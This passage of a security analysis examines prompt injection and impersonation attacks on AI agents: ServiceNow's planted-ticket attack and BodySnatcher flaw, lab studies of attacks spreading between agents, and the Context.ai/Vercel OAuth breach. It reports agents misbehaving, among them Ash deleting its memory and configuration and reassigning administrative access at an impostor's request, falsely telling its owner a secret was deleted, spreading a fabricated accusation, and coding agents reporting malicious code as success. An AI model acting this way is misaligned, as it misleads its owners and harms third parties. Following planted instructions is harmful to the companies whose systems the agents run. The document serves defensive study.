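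Administrators can also mark a ServiceNow agent "Public", which lets guests who have not signed in use it. This option is risky but fair, because an administrator has to choose it and its name describes the effect. The name "Discoverable" is much less clear. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer*, updated in March 2026, explains that a discoverable agent runs when it matches something a user has said. In Costello's test, however, the request for the second agent came from text in a ticket.

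The label also has practical consequences. When a supplier accepts that something is a vulnerability, it normally gets an identifier, a severity score and a fixed version, which security teams have routines for handling. When the supplier calls it intended behaviour, each of thousands of customers has to find the right documentation and work out which settings to change.

ServiceNow found a similar problem in an internal security test in 2025. Its staff got an HR agent to change employees' salaries, according to *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026). The agent was built for routine requests and was not supposed to use the function that writes to pay records, but nothing stopped it. Pat Casey, ServiceNow's chief technology officer, described this as a failure of permissions. The same reasoning applies to customers' agents, and is a reason to prefer safer defaults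 to clearer warnings.

ServiceNow has tightened several defaults. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes a release that requires whoever sets up an agent to define who can discover and use it. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, states that new instances block access to any agent that has no explicit access rule. Instances upgraded from earlier releases keep the old behaviour until an administrator opts in, so the customers who have used agents longest may have the weaker default.

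These rules would not have stopped the planted ticket, because the administrator was allowed to use both agents. ServiceNow warns against assuming that they limit what an agent does once it is running.

Role masking is more relevant. It limits an agent that runs as its user to an approved list of roles, which are bundles of permissions. Write U for the roles of the person who starts the task, and M₁, M₂ and M₃ for the approved lists of the workflow, the agent and the tool. As ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* describes it, the tool then runs with

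E = U ∩ M₁ ∩ M₂ ∩ M₃,

that is, only the roles that appear in all four. Suppose an administrator may read tickets, edit tickets and manage user accounts, and the agent's list includes only the first two. A planted instruction can no longer make the agent hand out the administrator role. It could probably still make the agent copy one ticket into another, because reading and editing tickets is the agent's job. To stop that, the platform would have to limit the agent to the ticket it was asked to process. OpenAI recommends this closer fit when it tells companies to "constrain authority to the task at hand".

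According to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent*, by March 2026 the company required role masking for agents that run as their user, although an administrator with sufficient access can tick a box that allows all roles. Masking does not apply to agents with a fixed identity of their own, which ServiceNow calls AI users. Companies use these when an agent needs more rights than the people who start it. Such an agent may have those extra rights when it reads a planted instruction, whoever started the task, so an attacker doesn't need to wait for an administrator to start it.

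### BodySnatcher: an email address as proof of identity

Costello's second finding, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420), was clearly a flaw. It let an outsider with no account act as any user of a company's ServiceNow instance, including an administrator, by supplying that user's email address.

The flaw began in Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot. Companies connect it to programs like Slack so that employees can file requests without logging in to ServiceNow. When a message arrives, the platform has to check which program sent it and which employee wrote it. AppOmni found that both checks were weak in the connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents.

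These connections used a fixed secret, the same for every customer, to identify the program. Anyone who learned it could use it against any company where the connections were active. Under ServiceNow's stated policy, "only credentialed agents are allowed to interact with sensitive environments". An attacker with the shared secret would have met that condition, even though a credential shared by every customer cannot identify a particular sender.

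The platform identified the employee by an email address, which it accepted from any sender that had the secret. It required no password or second factor. A company's single sign-on and multi-factor authentication didn't stop the attacker, who never went through the login page that used them.

Costello considered the impersonation fairly minor by itself. An attacker could send a message to support staff in an administrator's name, but the replies went to an address the attacker did not control. The older chatbot was also limited to conversations that developers had scripted.

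The agents made the flaw far more serious. ServiceNow had an interface that let outside agents give tasks to Now Assist agents using the A2A protocol. This interface required a login, but it passed tasks to the same internal system that handled chatbot messages. An attacker could therefore reach the agents through the chatbot's interface, which required only the shared secret and an email address.

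Customers could hardly have seen this. Costello found that any active agent would run outside testing if the user had the necessary permissions, although people generally understood that someone had to deploy it to a suitable chat channel first. Customers could not open the internal component responsible in the platform's design tool.

ServiceNow also supplied every customer with the Record Management agent, which at that time could create records in any table, including those for user accounts and role assignments. In Costello's demonstration the agent created a new account and made it an administrator, which gave an outsider full control of the instance.

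The agent's tool for creating records was in supervised mode, so the agent asked for confirmation before each change. The request went to the person whose name was on the conversation, and the platform had already accepted the attacker as that person. Costello could not see the questions but sent approval anyway, and the agent continued. An approval step therefore depends on a reliable check of who gives the approval.

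### Severity, the fix and evidence of use

AppOmni reported BodySnatcher on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed most of its hosted instances on 30 October and emailed customers about the flaw. Customers that run the software themselves had to install updates that ServiceNow provided. The public record of the flaw appeared on 12 January 2026.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) lists ServiceNow's own score for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10, the same score Microsoft gave EchoLeak. AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found to date. The score alone doesn't support that ranking, though full control of an instance is about the worst outcome a ServiceNow customer could have. The record classifies the weakness as execution with unnecessary privileges, which describes the overpowered agent well but not the failure to require proof of identity, which let an outsider reach the agent.

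There is no sign that anyone used the flaw in an attack. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow had no evidence of exploitation before its October fix. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had recorded none as of 14 January 2026, but that was two days after the flaw became public, too early to rule out later attacks on companies that were slow to update their own copies.

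ServiceNow changed the shared credentials and removed the Record Management agent. Costello accepts that these changes closed the vulnerability but calls them point-in-time fixes, because customers can build equally powerful agents and link accounts just as loosely in their own connections.

### Which settings would have contained each attack

In the planted-ticket attack, the platform correctly identified the ordinary user who wrote the ticket and the administrator who started the agent, but it set no limit on how far the ticket's text could direct the administrator's authority. In BodySnatcher, the agent did what its apparent user asked, but that user was an attacker whose claimed identity the platform had accepted without proof. Most settings that help against one attack therefore do little against the other.

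| Setting | Planted ticket | BodySnatcher | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each change (supervised mode) | Gives the administrator a chance to refuse | No help, because the attacker gives the approval | Someone must review every change |
| Separate teams for separate tasks | Keeps the ticket reader from recruiting the stronger agent | No help, because the attacker calls that agent directly | Agents cannot combine on requests that nobody planned for |
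| Role masking | Stops the grant of administrator rights, but probably not the copying | Limits what the impostor can do, if the list is short | Tasks fail when they need a role that is not on the list |
| Second factor when linking an account | No help, because all identities are genuine | Stops the impersonation | Employees must complete an extra step |
| Switching off unused agents | Helps if the stronger agent is unused | Removes that agent from reach | Someone must restore an agent when it is needed |

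AppOmni's main recommendation against planted instructions is supervised mode. This would work if the administrator read each request carefully, since a request to copy a confidential ticket into a stranger's ticket ought to look odd. But a help desk that handles hundreds of tickets a day bought agents so that its staff wouldn't have to read each one closely, and people who approve routine changes all day may stop reading them. It makes sense to require approval only for tools that send data out, change access rights or write to sensitive records.

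Separate teams require less attention, because an administrator sets them up once. The planted text could still make the remaining agents misuse whatever tools they have, but a team that only reads and summarises tickets cannot copy one ticket into another. The company gives up some of the convenience that ServiceNow built discovery to provide. A more drastic setting, listed in ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference*, stops Virtual Agent from using agents at all and leaves it answering questions.

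A second factor would have been the most direct defence against BodySnatcher, and ServiceNow already had a setting that let customers require one for any connection. However, AppOmni warns that the setting alone does not enforce the second factor, because the script that links the accounts must also carry out the check.

Role masking is the only access limit in the table that restricts the agent both when a real administrator has been misled and when an impostor is posing as one. It also takes continuing work. ServiceNow notes a similar problem with access rules, which make a workflow fail if its user lacks access to any agent or tool assigned to it, even one that the run would not have used. An administrator facing repeated failures will be tempted to allow all roles.

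ServiceNow has also promoted a way to stop agents that have already gone wrong. Fortune (2026) describes a May 2026 demonstration in which the company staged a prompt injection against a pricing agent. A presenter pressed one button to revoke the agent's permissions and trace what it had done. This could limit the damage from either attack if somebody notices in time. The automatic kill switch in ServiceNow's reference documentation would help less, because it only warns by default and it detects runaway repetition. Its threshold is 25 different records that each trigger the agent several times, whereas Costello's first attack needed one planted ticket.

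## Experiments on how attacks pass between agents

The reach formula for the invoice company assumed that an agent does whatever another agent asks. Costello's planted ticket showed that ServiceNow's agents could do this, but not how often they would. Several studies have since measured how often agents comply in laboratory systems. Another study gave six agents functioning email and chat accounts and let researchers spend two weeks trying to mislead them.

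### A false error report

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested whether a hostile web page or file could make a team of agents run an attacker's program. They used AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks that supply ready-made teams. A typical team has an orchestrator and separate agents that read files, browse the web, write code and run it. In the tests, the user asked for something harmless, such as the contents of a page.

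Agents in such a team exchange both results and reports about the work, such as errors and notices of completion. The orchestrator uses these reports to decide which agent to call next. The hostile page contained a fake error report that presented running a program as the fix. The reading agent passed the text on, and the orchestrator treated it as the reading agent's own report and called the agent that runs code. Nothing checked whether the error came from the reading tool or from the page.

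The researchers ran AutoGen with three kinds of orchestrator and the other two frameworks with their standard orchestrators. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, and the Flash and Pro versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, although Crew AI worked only with the OpenAI models. They ran each pairing of orchestrator and model 60 times, with ten runs for each combination of two wordings of the user's request and three formats of false error. An attack succeeded if the system tried to run the program, which would have given an outsider remote control of the machine.

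Attacks through web pages succeeded between 2% of the time, for MetaGPT on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 100%, for one AutoGen team on GPT-4o mini. The paper reports averages of 45% to 64% per orchestrator, but the AutoGen averages seem to come from a separate test with local files. Averages calculated from the per-model figures for web pages are about 49% to 77%. Older prompt injection templates succeeded at most 1% of the time.

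GPT-4o never ran the program when a user asked for it directly, and it refused outright in 72% of those runs. The web page attack still succeeded in 58% to 90% of runs on the same model, depending on the orchestrator. One agent's refusal protects a team only if the other agents are made to abide by it. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, so the file-reading agent wrote some, with a comment warning against running it, and the next agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent marked the code as malicious but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code.

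These models are now old, and results on newer ones are mixed. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, gave single agents and teams the same web tasks and tools. One of their attacks led two agents to delegate a task back and forth until the run crashed, which cannot happen to a single agent. It succeeded in an average of 80% of runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attack and detected it 92% of the time. Extra security instructions cut one model's failure rate from 100% to 8% but helped the others only modestly.

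Success rates for other attacks also vary by model. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that, in a set of tasks that included legal filings, hostile content misled GPT-5.2 in about 66% of cases, GPT-5.4 in about 58%, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 10% to 13%. A company therefore can't assume that the 2025 failure rates still apply, or that a newer model has solved the problem.

### When a position stands in for a credential

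Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, blame missing checks between agents more than the models. They began with 147 logs of agents working on two public benchmarks, in which people had labelled 836 errors. They kept the 452 errors, found in 108 logs, that an attacker could provoke, that recurred at the same point and that spread beyond the agent where they began. Nobody had attacked these runs, and all 147 had received a perfect security score from the benchmark that supplied them.

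The study identifies three boundaries that agent pipelines usually leave unverified. One is the content boundary, which should keep fetched text apart from the operator's instructions. Its absence makes prompt injection possible. Another is the delegation boundary, which should ensure that agents follow the plan they were given. In most frameworks, the plan is only text in a model's context, and no outside program compares it with the steps the agents take. In one log, the orchestrator planned four searches and then answered without doing any of them.

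The identity boundary should ensure that a reply comes from the agent that was asked. Write ρᵢ for a position in the pipeline, aᵢ for the agent assigned to it and p for whatever process answers there. Bappy and colleagues give this condition:

id(p) = aᵢ ⟺ verify_cred(p, aᵢ) = 1.

The system should treat a process p as agent aᵢ if and only if p passes a cryptographic check of a credential belonging to aᵢ. According to the study, current frameworks use a much weaker rule and accept any process that answers at ρᵢ as aᵢ.

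Checking an agent's credential, rather than trusting its address, matters most when a call fails and the system tries again. Suppose the invoice company's matcher runs on a separate server and doesn't answer in time, so the workflow repeats the call to the same address. If an attacker now controls what answers there, the workflow passes a reply such as "order found, amounts agree" to the payer as if it came from the matcher. With a credential check, the workflow would discard the reply because the impostor doesn't have the matcher's key.

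In 45 of the logs, agents repeated failed tool calls without checking that the same endpoint answered. This does not show that anyone could easily have exploited the missing check, because an attacker would first have to take over an address or a server, which is much harder than sending an email. If all the agents run inside one program that outsiders cannot enter, their positions in it may identify them well enough. The risk is greater when different suppliers run the agents, but even then a credential would not stop a forged email from misleading a genuine matcher.

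Bappy and colleagues report 1,080 attack runs on a pipeline of ten agents, using GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 in turn. Without an attack, the pipeline completed 80% of its tasks correctly.

| Attack | Boundary | What counted as success | Success rate across the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in fetched content | Content | The text passed at least two handovers without a warning | 61–72% |
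| False result or verdict from one agent | Delegation | The orchestrator accepted it without verification | 79–83% |
| False signal that the work is finished | Delegation | The agents' compliance with the plan fell below half | 81–86% |
| Impostor in an agent's position | Identity | Later agents accepted and forwarded its output | 76–78% |

The pipeline included a reviewer, a critic and a validator, but it recovered from at most 22% of successful attacks. Like the other agents, all three were language models, and they worked from the same unverified messages. Adding a reviewing agent is therefore a weak substitute for checking against independent information.

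The study's evidence is too weak to support its conclusion that attack success depends on the architecture and not on the model. The researchers offer a formula as support, but they assume that the model can be left out of it, even though the models write the messages that pass or fail each check. They also argue that success varied far more between attacks than between models, but part of that variation comes from each attack having its own definition of success. The paper is also careless in places. It calls content injection the most effective attack, although its success rate was the lowest, and it mentions 20 tasks when 1,080 runs would require 30.

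The experiments provide good support for the weaker conclusion that every model tested sometimes lets an attack through when a check is missing, and that the choice of model affects how often.

### Proposed, authorised and executed

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three events that other studies often merge. An agent *proposes* an action when it asks a tool to carry it out. The action has a *valid authorisation* when the required parties have signed for it. The tool *executes* the action when it makes the requested change. If an agent asks to pay a false expense claim and the payment service refuses, the payment has been proposed but not executed, so whether the attack succeeded depends on which event the researchers count.

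In this design, the tool checks each authorisation with ordinary code. The signatures must cover the particular action and object, they must be recent enough, and the signers must include a group the company's policy accepts. The agent sees only a description of the authorisation, so it cannot verify the signatures itself.

The researchers gave each of four models 240 cases in which the claim was false and the authorisation invalid. Llama 4 Maverick proposed the action in 54.2% of them, Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The tool never executed the action, because the code rejects every invalid authorisation. The Llama system would therefore seem safe in a test that counted payments but dangerous in one that counted proposals. A company should record both, since the proposals indicate what would happen if someone misconfigured the check.

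A valid authorisation can still support a false claim if an attacker controls enough signers. Zhu and colleagues measure this with the *authority cut*, the smallest number of signers that an attacker must compromise. Write 𝒬ₓ for the collection of groups that may authorise action x. Then

κ(x) = min |Q|, taken over every group Q in 𝒬ₓ.

Suppose the invoice company requires any two of three signers, who represent purchasing (P), the warehouse (W) and accounts (A). The accepted pairs are {P, W}, {P, A} and {W, A}, so κ = 2. An attacker who has only the purchasing key cannot produce a valid authorisation, because {P} contains none of the pairs. An attacker who also has the warehouse key can authorise payment for boxes that nobody ordered, and the payment service will accept the authorisation without a signature from accounts.

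Suppose a payment needs approval from two of three signers, and each signer's key has an independent 5% chance of being in an attacker's hands. The chance that at least two keys are compromised is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. If one named signer could approve payments alone, the chance would be 5%. If any one of the three could approve alone, it would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, so adding signers increases the risk unless the rule requires them to agree.

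The calculation depends on the signers being independent. The study assumes that nobody shares or forges keys, and that honest signers do not sign false claims without support. The second assumption is doubtful if the signers are agents. If the purchasing and warehouse agents both rely on the same forged email, one message can produce two genuine signatures without a stolen key. The calculated authority cut would still be two, but it would be two in practice if the purchasing agent checked the order database and the warehouse agent checked what was delivered.

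The experimental test of the cut is narrow. It used 80 tasks and ran only on Llama, because trial runs with Claude and Nemotron failed behavioural conditions that the researchers had set in advance. False payments went through in every case at the cut and in none below it. This confirms that the tool applied its rule, but gives little evidence of how other models would behave.

Signatures can also affect the agent that reads them. In a separate test with 24 tasks, an authenticated delegation made Claude and Nemotron 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to choose the protected action when the claim was false. The increase was similar when the claim was true, so the models became more willing to act but no better at recognising false claims. This also limits what signed delegation records can achieve. Agents can also be too cautious. In another test under a two-of-three rule, Claude chose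 the action in only 0.8% of cases where the claim was true. A payment system like that would prevent fraud but also block almost all legitimate payments.

### Six agents with email and chat

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a much less controlled setting. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging, memory and tools. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command and edit their own instructions.

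For two weeks in early 2026, twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail. The study describes eleven main cases, nearly all failures, and five more in which the agents largely withstood the attempt. It gives no failure rates, because one documented failure was enough to show that a weakness existed.

Several failures concerned who counted as an agent's owner. One researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of the owner of an agent called Ash. In a channel where Ash had already refused the researcher's requests, Ash noticed that the fixed user ID was not the owner's and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash accepted the display name as proof of ownership. On the researcher's instructions, Ash deleted the files that held its memory and configuration and reassigned administrative access. Discord had supplied a reliable identifier in the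 user ID, but no control outside the model required Ash to check it.

Owners also received false reports. A researcher who did not own Ash asked it to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually wiped its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Nobody had tampered with the report, but it misled the owner, who also lost the agent's email connection.

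Harmful instructions travelled between agents through a shared document. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in certain ways. Ash then tried to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher added a list of banned members, Ash removed people from the server. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being told to. The study reports no harm by the second agent, but the link gave the researcher a possible way to influence it.

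Some of the harm could have reached people outside the experiment. After the two weeks, a researcher posing as Ash's owner asked Ash to spread a fabricated accusation against a named person. Ash emailed it to its whole contact list, and people began asking about the message within minutes. A real victim would have had no relationship with the agent or its owner, and no way to stop the message.

Agents could also waste resources when their messages contained nothing harmful. A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages, and they continued for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, which costs very little. The lack of a set end to the exchange was a larger problem, and Flux had created a scheduled job to keep checking for messages.

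The same channels carried useful warnings. When a researcher sent the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, similar requests to move files, Doug refused and Mira complied. They later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, where Doug warned Mira that the requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira said it would stop complying. In another test, an agent refused to broadcast a disguised malicious message to other agents. A company that blocked all conversation between agents would block such warnings as well as attacks.

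However, agreement between agents can be misleading. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the email, but they checked the claim by asking that Discord account. If the account had really been stolen, the thief would have said it was secure. The agents then reassured each other, which added no evidence because both relied on the same source. The two-of-three rule has the same weakness if its signers share a source.

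### Does the shape of the network matter?

Routing everything through an orchestrator would give the invoice company fewer links to check, but the experiments do not show that this layout resists attacks better in general.

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. They gave harmful tasks to a single agent and to teams of four specialists arranged in three ways. In a star, all messages go through an orchestrator. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a mesh, the agents send messages directly to one another. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that each arrangement completed with GPT-4o.

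| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser | 100 | 10.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| Writing code | 160 | 9.4 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 20.6 |
| Operating a desktop computer | 44 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 13.6 |

The star was the worst arrangement for browsing but the best of the three teams for the other two kinds of task. The researchers suggest that the results depend on how much of the request each agent can see. In the browser star, the orchestrator split a harmful request into clicks and form entries that looked innocent separately. In the mesh, every agent saw the whole goal and could refuse. In the coding chain, later agents received what looked like an ordinary specification. This explanation is plausible, but the desktop results add little support because the star and mesh differ there by only two tasks.

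The safer browser mesh also completed fewer legitimate tasks than the star, 81% compared with 98%. With GPT-5.4, the teams completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the harmful coding tasks when the researchers varied the agents' roles. How the agents are connected seems to matter most when the model is not very good at refusing harmful tasks.

These experiments used a malicious user, but the invoice company is mainly worried about malicious email. Triedman and colleagues tested hostile content, using a fixed order of agents and two kinds of central orchestrator. In the web page test, attacks succeeded 67% to 77% of the time on average across AutoGen's three arrangements. The choice of model made a much larger difference, with success rates ranging from 33% to 88% within a single arrangement.

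Zhu and colleagues tested whether the route a message takes between agents matters apart from its wording. They counted an effect as large if it was at least ten percentage points and its confidence interval excluded zero. When the final message stayed the same, none of 27 comparisons between routes showed a large effect. When agents along the way could rewrite the message, ten of 27 comparisons showed one, but no effect recurred in three or more models. In one setting, changing the route reduced the execution of false claims by 33 points with GPT-5.4 and 17 with Claude, but increased it by 7 with Llama. The route may therefore matter mainly because it affects how agents rewrite the message. The study can't prove this, because the route and the wording changed together when agents could rewrite the message.

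Malla and Siby describe how rewriting could help an attacker. In one of their scenarios, a request to check a link in an email becomes, after several handovers, a request to enter the user's saved password. The agent that holds the passwords never receives the suspicious email. Similarly, the invoice company's payer receives "approved invoice" and not the supplier's original words. Passing along the original email would restore the missing context but would also expose the payer directly to any instructions in it. A better option is for ordinary code to pass on a few fixed fields and the source of each.

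Bappy and colleagues used the same pipeline throughout, so their results show what happens when its checks are missing but don't show whether a differently structured pipeline would do better.

### How far the results carry over

The percentages in these studies mostly measure what happens after hostile material has reached an agent, which is different from the chance that an attack on a company will succeed. Suppose that an email filter lets through 1% of hostile emails, the agents comply with half of those, and the payment check misses one false payment in ten. If these events are independent, a hostile email succeeds with probability 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1, or one in 2,000. The experiments estimate only the agents' compliance rate, which is 0.5 in this example. An attacker can also send many emails, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

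The researchers also chose attacks they expected to work, which is reasonable for finding weaknesses but makes the rates a poor guide to typical attacks. But they often stopped after a few variants, while a criminal with money at stake could keep adjusting. The impersonation of Ash's owner worked only after several researchers had tried and failed.

Tests with simulated tools can overstate or understate how vulnerable agents are. Zhu and colleagues used invented records and payments, and an agent might be more cautious with real money, or less cautious if the real request looked more routine. Their tasks also had one protected action and a clear right answer. Real invoices can lack order numbers, cover part deliveries or come from suppliers that have changed their names, which gives agents and staff more reasons to accept an exception.

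Newer models may be considerably safer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, which declined to interfere in all of Kanchi's runs, are newer than any Claude model in these experiments. But newer models don't resist every attack. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) used the same OpenClaw framework as *Agents of Chaos* to test attempts to hijack the resources that agents use. The attacks succeeded 89.6% of the time with GPT-5.5, 84.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 82.8% with Qwen3.8-Max. Companies also keep using older or cheaper models, so the relevant result for a company is the one for the model it runs.

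The experiments lacked many controls that a careful company would have. Triedman and colleagues kept the frameworks close to their default settings, and Shapira and colleagues gave their agents unrestricted command lines. Hagag and colleagues tested no monitoring agents or policy checks. A company could block unknown network connections, which would have stopped the remote control in Triedman's attack even if the program had run. It could also deny the reading agent any route to the agent that runs code.

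In practice, though, such controls may be missing or badly fitted. Costello's planted ticket worked on a commercial product with its injection protection switched on, which is good evidence that the basic failure also occurs outside laboratories.

A company can get more relevant figures by testing a copy of its own workflow with the same models and permissions. The invoice company, for example, could send the reader a harmless false invoice and record whether the matcher accepts it, whether the payer proposes a payment and whether the payment service executes it. The test should include a retry after a failed call, because a workflow that checks identity on the first attempt may skip the check on the second. The company should repeat the test after changing a model, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 gave very different results in the same team.

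## Context.ai and Vercel: one employee's AI tool and customers' secrets

A company can test only the agents it knows about. On 19 April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for other companies, disclosed that an attacker had entered its internal systems through an AI tool that one employee used. The tool came from Context.ai, a small AI company. The attacker read keys and passwords that some customers had stored with Vercel. Customers could be affected even if they had no dealings with Context.ai.

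Context.ai had launched the tool, AI Office Suite, in June 2025 for individuals who sign up on their own. Its agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could also let them act in other applications. To do so, the agents needed OAuth grants, the same kind of standing permission that lets the invoice company's reader access the mailbox.

When a user grants a supplier access to a Google account, Google issues the supplier a token, a string of characters that the supplier's software presents to get in. The user logs in with a password and any second factor before approving the grant, but after that the software needs only the token. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) notes that such tokens can keep working after a password change and that companies rarely review them after approval. The supplier has to store the tokens of all its users, so an intruder who copies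 them may get into many companies at once.

### The route from Context.ai to customers' keys

The breach probably began when a Context.ai employee downloaded cheats for an online game. According to the security company Hudson Rock, malware that steals passwords infected the employee's computer in February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the employee had been downloading Roblox cheats, a common source of this malware, and that the stolen data included logins for Google Workspace, Google's office suite for companies.

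In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment, the servers it rented from Amazon. According to its statement, *Security Update* (2026), it stopped the intrusion, hired the forensic firm CrowdStrike, told one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the environment down. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. Shutting down the servers would not have cancelled any copied tokens, because Google decides whether to accept them.

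Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and went from there into an internal environment. After moving through further systems, the attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program receives from outside its code, such as a database's address and password.

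| Boundary | Who was supposed to control it | What was enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Context.ai's servers to its users' tokens | Context.ai | Too little to keep the intruder from the tokens, which Context.ai thinks were probably taken |
| Context.ai's tool to the employee's Google account | The employee, who approved the grant, and Vercel, which managed the account | A valid token was required, but it carried very broad permissions |
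| Google account to Vercel account | Vercel | Not disclosed |
| Employee's Vercel account to customers' stored values | Vercel | Not disclosed, but the attacker got far enough to decrypt some values |
| Reading one stored value | The customer, who could mark it "sensitive" | Marked values could not be read back, and unmarked ones could |
| Stored key to the customer's database or other service | The customer and that service | Often only that the key is valid |

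The two undisclosed steps are the most important gap in the public account. Trend Micro suggests that the attacker could have used single sign-on, found credentials in the employee's email or files, or gone through another connected tool. Each route would need a different fix. A stricter login might stop an attacker who relies on single sign-on, but it would do little to stop one who finds a working key in an old email.

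The reach formula for the invoice company applies to accounts as well as agents. The grant formally covered one person's Google account, but it reached everything that account could open and everything those systems could open in turn, including other companies' passwords. A person looking at Google's approval screen could not have seen how far the grant reached.

### "Vercel is not a Context customer"

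Context.ai said in its statement that Vercel was not a customer, which seems to be correct in the commercial sense. It added that at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The security of Vercel's email and documents therefore depended on the security of Context.ai's servers.

Vercel had no contract with Context.ai, so it would have had little reason to expect a warning. A company that buys software can ask about the supplier's security and require prompt notice of a breach. A supplier whose users signed up as individual consumers may have no security contact at their employers. Context.ai didn't warn Vercel in March, but that may have had nothing to do with the missing contract, since Context.ai didn't yet know about the stolen tokens.

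Hudson Rock judged the infected Context.ai employee to be a core member of a team called "context-inc" on Vercel's platform, which suggests that Context.ai was itself a customer of Vercel.

CyberScoop reports that each company put at least some of the blame on the other. Context.ai pointed out that Vercel's own settings appeared to have allowed an employee to grant such broad access. Vercel's bulletin does not address this criticism. Both companies had a chance to stop the attack. Context.ai was responsible for protecting the tokens, and Vercel could have restricted what its employees could approve, since Google Workspace has a central page where administrators can control which outside applications get access.

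Leaving the decision to the employee was a poor arrangement, however careful the employee was. A work account contains messages from colleagues and customers, and often documents that belong to whole teams. One person who wanted help with a presentation could give an outside company access to all of it. Neither bulletin mentions anyone at Vercel reviewing the tool first.

There was also more than one possible way in. OX Security, another security company, believes the access began when the employee installed Context.ai's browser extension and signed in with the work account. The extension had a separate OAuth grant to read files in Google Drive. Google removed the extension from the Chrome store on 27 March, 23 days before Vercel's disclosure, but removal does not necessarily cancel permissions users have already granted.

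The grant also made Vercel depend indirectly on suppliers that the employee may never have heard of. Context.ai rented servers, and its agents acted in users' applications through another company's service, which its statement does not name. A register of Vercel's contracted suppliers would not have listed these transitive dependencies or Context.ai itself.

A company can find such dependencies by reviewing the permissions it has granted rather than its contracts. Trend Micro recommends treating every OAuth application as a supplier, reviewing it before approval and renewing that approval regularly, and revoking any application that nobody has used for 90 days. Checking promptly matters because many Google Workspace plans keep OAuth activity logs for only six months by default. Vercel advised every Google Workspace administrator to check for the Context.ai application, which potentially exposed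 hundreds of users across many organisations.

A company can reasonably let employees approve applications that ask only for a name and email address, and require a review for anything that reads mail or files. This rule would have required a review of an "Allow All" grant. Blocking every new tool until a committee has approved it would be safer, but employees who find this too slow may copy company documents into personal accounts, which the company can't see.

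### What the "sensitive" setting did

Vercel's customers could protect an environment variable by marking it as "sensitive". The attacker read the values of unmarked variables, but Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had read the values of any sensitive ones.

Several accounts, including Trend Micro's, describe the unmarked values as unencrypted, although Trend Micro also quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as stating that Vercel encrypts all of them in storage. Vercel's *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, which introduced the setting, supports Rauch. All variables were encrypted. The system could decrypt sensitive ones only while building a customer's application, but it could also decrypt unmarked ones later so that members of the customer's team could look them up.

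Encryption in storage protects against someone who copies the disks, but not against someone who gets into a system that is allowed to decrypt, as this attacker did. A customer who read that Vercel encrypts all variables could easily have concluded that the unmarked ones were safe from an intruder too.

At the time, a new variable was not marked as sensitive unless the customer chose otherwise. This default is convenient for values developers may want to check, such as a website's public address, but poor for database passwords. Variables should instead be sensitive by default, because forgetting to mark a password as sensitive can expose the whole database, while forgetting to mark a harmless setting as readable only means that someone has to type it in again.

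SiliconANGLE (2026) suggests that customers may have left values unmarked because they weren't important, which would limit the damage, but notes that some may have forgotten to mark them. Vercel told customers to treat every unmarked key, token and password as potentially exposed and to replace it.

Within days, Vercel made new values sensitive by default if they are for the live application or for preview versions of it, according to the release notes for its command-line tool (NewReleases, *github vercel/vercel vercel@51.8.0*). Values for development, where programmers test on their own machines, cannot be made sensitive, so they remain readable. A developer who copies a live database password into the development settings therefore leaves it readable there.

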